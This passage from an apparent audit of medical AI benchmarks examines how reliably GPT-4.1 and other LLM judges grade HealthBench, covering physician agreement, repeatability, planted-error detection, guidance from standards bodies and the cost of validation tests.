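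*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different formula that gives credit for avoiding harmful content, so the reply that scored 58% would score (7 + 8) / (12 + 8) = 75%. The paper discloses the change and notes that it raises the scores. An auditor who finds two different HealthBench scores for one model should compare the formulas first.

### HealthBench: agreement with physicians

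OpenAI's strongest evidence is a public set of 60,896 physicians' verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these verdicts. It cites OpenAI's macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 and its finding that the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%.

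In the public data, physicians marked 77% of the criteria "met". A judge that always marked "met" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44, and one that guessed at random in the same proportions as the physicians would have 0.50. GPT-4.1's 0.709 is clearly better than either. But if GPT-4.1 marks "met" as often as the physicians do, its score implies that it accepts about 45% of the criteria that a physician rejected.

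A second physician would do no better than GPT-4.1. Physicians disagree on 22.5% of the cases, with a kappa of only about 0.37. This disagreement rate implies that when one physician says "not met", another says "met" nearly half the time. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4.1 is a reasonable substitute for one more physician, and that a single physician's verdict is a poor standard. An auditor could get a better standard by keeping only the cases on which several physicians agree, though this would leave out the close calls.

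Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would barely help. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding the missing context might help a little, although missing context and ambiguous wording together explain only about 3% of the variance.

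The physicians' verdicts are also limited to 34 general criteria that recur in many conversations. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), these make up only 14% of the criteria in the full benchmark. Physicians wrote the other 86% for individual questions, and the released verdicts do not show how well GPT-4.1 applies those.

### HealthBench: repeats and other judges

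OpenAI's paper reports repeat runs and worst-of-k scores, which count only the lowest-scoring of k replies to each question. The repeat runs measure how much a model's overall score varies, but as in the earlier reruns, many individual verdicts can change while the overall score stays steady. The worst-of-k scores show that a model with a good average can still give some poor replies, but taking the minimum also tends to select replies that the grader happened to score too low.

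Farrow and colleagues ran the missing item-level test. They had GPT-4.1 regrade 1,921 stored pairs of replies on another day, at temperature zero and with the caches cleared. Each pair contained a reply and a copy with a planted error. The comparison within a pair (which version scored higher, or a tie) came out the same in 86.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.765. Each comparison rests on about 23 verdicts, so a single verdict must change much less often than 13% of the time. If most of the changed comparisons came from one changed verdict, the rate would be about 0.6%. GPT-4.1 is therefore fairly repeatable on single criteria, but less so when deciding which of two similar replies is better.

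The same researchers repeated the grading with judges from two other companies. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges.

| Judges | General criteria | Question-specific criteria | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.310 | 0.752 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4.1 and GLM 5.2 | 0.436 | 0.757 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 | 0.610 | 0.823 | 0.798 |

The judges disagree most on the general criteria, which are the only ones with physicians' verdicts. GPT-4.1 may therefore agree with physicians more on the question-specific criteria than 0.709 suggests, but testing this would require physicians' verdicts on those criteria too.

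A change of judge seems to matter less for aggregate scores. *Health-SCORE* (2026) graded GPT-5's replies with both GPT-4.1 and o3, and the scores on five aspects of quality, such as accuracy and communication, differed by at most 1.2 points. But both judges and the tested model come from OpenAI and may share blind spots, which weakens this evidence. Farrow and colleagues' comparison of judges also used replies from only one model, o3, so neither study can show whether changing the judge would change a ranking of different companies' models. Farrow and colleagues note that OpenAI's own paper found some variation in scores between judges and attributed it to having tuned the benchmark to GPT-4.1.

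### HealthBench: planted errors and irrelevant changes

HealthBench does worst on sensitivity. Farrow and colleagues planted one medical error at a time in o3's replies, without looking at the criteria. GPT-4.1 scored the original higher in 31.1% of pairs, both versions the same in 57.7%, and the faulty version higher in 11.2%. If chance explains the 11.2% and favours each version equally often, it also explains about 11 of the 31.1 points, so the benchmark detected only about a fifth of the errors.

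| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Replies with no question-specific criterion about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |

The last column explains much of the result. A physician who writes criteria in advance can foresee that a reply should send a patient with chest pain to hospital, but can't list every dose a model might get wrong. A better judge helps only partly. On a similar set of errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original higher in 39.8% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4.1.

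Some of the planted errors may not have deserved a lower score. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But they agreed strongly that wrong doses could change the diagnosis or treatment, and wrong doses were among the errors HealthBench missed most often. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model covers the points physicians expected, but very weak evidence that its doses are right.

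*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations but left the replies unchanged, so a correct judge should have reversed its verdict. The judge did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with replies from one model and 32.2% of those with replies from another. An auditor can run this test cheaply on whichever judge a benchmark uses.

The main gap in OpenAI's own evidence is tests of invariance. Farrow and colleagues cite a later experiment by Sharma in which negating sentences changed HealthBench scores strongly and adding irrelevant material changed them far less, which is the right pattern. An audit should still mark layout, tone and the wording of the judge's instructions as untested.

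### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask and uses GPT-5.4 as its new judge. Its 525 cases came from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026). *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a scoring procedure that adjusts for reply length, one of the irrelevant features that the original did not control for.

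The successor is even less sensitive to planted errors. In Farrow and colleagues' test, 89.2% of the faulty replies got the same score as the originals. One likely reason is that its cases have 2.2 criteria on average, compared with 11.5 for the HealthBench questions they tested. Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable because the questions, the judge and the formula all changed.

*MDIA* raises the possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the benchmark. Here OpenAI does both and also supplies the judge. Public verdicts partly address this problem, and they made most of this audit possible.

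### How common this reporting is

HealthBench still provides more evidence than most benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, including validating the automatic evaluator and considering how sensitive results are to the input. Most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. Each practice earned 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good, so a benchmark could reach that level with no points for statistical significance.

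The later surveys described at the start found little improvement. They mostly count papers that reported any check, so the share with adequate checks is presumably even lower.

Reuel and colleagues also recommend that a benchmark reliably detect a 1% improvement, though they left this out of their scoring. This target is demanding because a smallest detectable difference of one point requires a standard error of 0.36 points. The hospital's judge has a test-retest disagreement of 8.5%, so reducing its random error alone to 0.36 points would take about 3,300 items.

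### What official documents ask for

NIST's draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. In November it published a draft on another subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.

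AI 800-2 allows but does not require high-stakes assessments to focus on the worst case. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, recommends that NIST go further and make reliability a separate objective of evaluation. Under the comment's definition of reliability, that would include tests with reworded instructions.

The NAAIMES guide, in full the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, builds on the NIST draft. The UK's AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first such document. Nobody has to follow it, but it is specific on several points:

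- **Repeats:** run several trials per item and report the uncertainty.
- **Validation of the judge:** compare its verdicts with people's on a representative sample, and consider using several judges.
- **Worst case:** choose worst-case statistics when the purpose is to assess risk.
- **Perturbations:** check the judge for bias. The guide does not describe invariance or sensitivity tests for doing so.

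The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal force. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but the NAAIMES summary does not list tests that would prove these properties. Repeat runs are the obvious evidence for reproducibility, and any serious case for internal validity includes a check of the judge. The three terms less clearly imply a duty to report worst-case scores.

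Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to its measures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, whether or not they have signed. Neither places a duty on researchers who only publish a benchmark. A developer could comply with all of these documents without ever testing whether its judge detects a planted error.

### What the tests cost

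NAAIMES does not specify which checks a team with little money should do first. The table estimates the number of judge calls for a benchmark with 500 items, one tested model and one call per answer.

| Test | Full version | Calls | Minimum version | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | All answers | 500 | All answers | 500 |
| Regrading stored answers | Ten times | 5,000 | Once | 500 |
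| Complete reruns | Ten | 5,000 | One | 500 |
| Irrelevant changes | Four, each graded twice | 4,000 | Layout, graded once | 500 |
| Planted errors | Three sizes in 200 answers, plus 200 repaired answers | 800 | One size in 100 answers | 100 |
| Other judges | Three, on all answers | 1,500 | One, on 200 answers | 200 |
| Worst case | Ten wordings of the questions | 5,000 | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | **21,800** | | **2,300** |

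A benchmark like HealthBench needs many more calls because the judge grades each criterion separately. The 500 questions that Farrow and colleagues used have 5,804 criteria, or about 11.6 per question, so the full version needs about 253,000 calls and the minimum about 27,000.

They spent $631 on HealthBench grading, and their main experiments involved about 127,000 verdicts, so each verdict cost half a cent or less. At half a cent each, the full set of tests would cost about $1,300 and the minimum set about $130. Asking the judge about all the criteria in one call would be cheaper, but that would be a different grading method and would need its own tests.

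People's time costs far more. If two physicians both spend five minutes on each of 300 answers, they need a total of 50 hours, and somebody also has to check the planted errors. The human grades are the only part that measures how often the judge is wrong, so even on a small budget, the minimum version should keep them for about 100 good and 100 bad answers, which takes about 33 hours at the same pace.

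The minimum gives rough but usable figures. One regrading of 500 answers measures a disagreement rate of 8.5% to within about 2.4 points, and 100 planted errors measure a detection rate of 70% to within about 9 points. The minimum will catch a judge that is badly unstable, misses most errors or gives scores that depend heavily on layout, but it is not enough for a decision that depends on the worst case, such as publishing a model's weights.

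A team does not have to repeat most of this work for every model. If the judge's version, instructions and settings stay the same, the team can reuse the regrading and planted-error results for the next model after checking a small sample of that model's answers by hand. Benchmark makers could save every user this work by running the tests once and releasing the verdicts.
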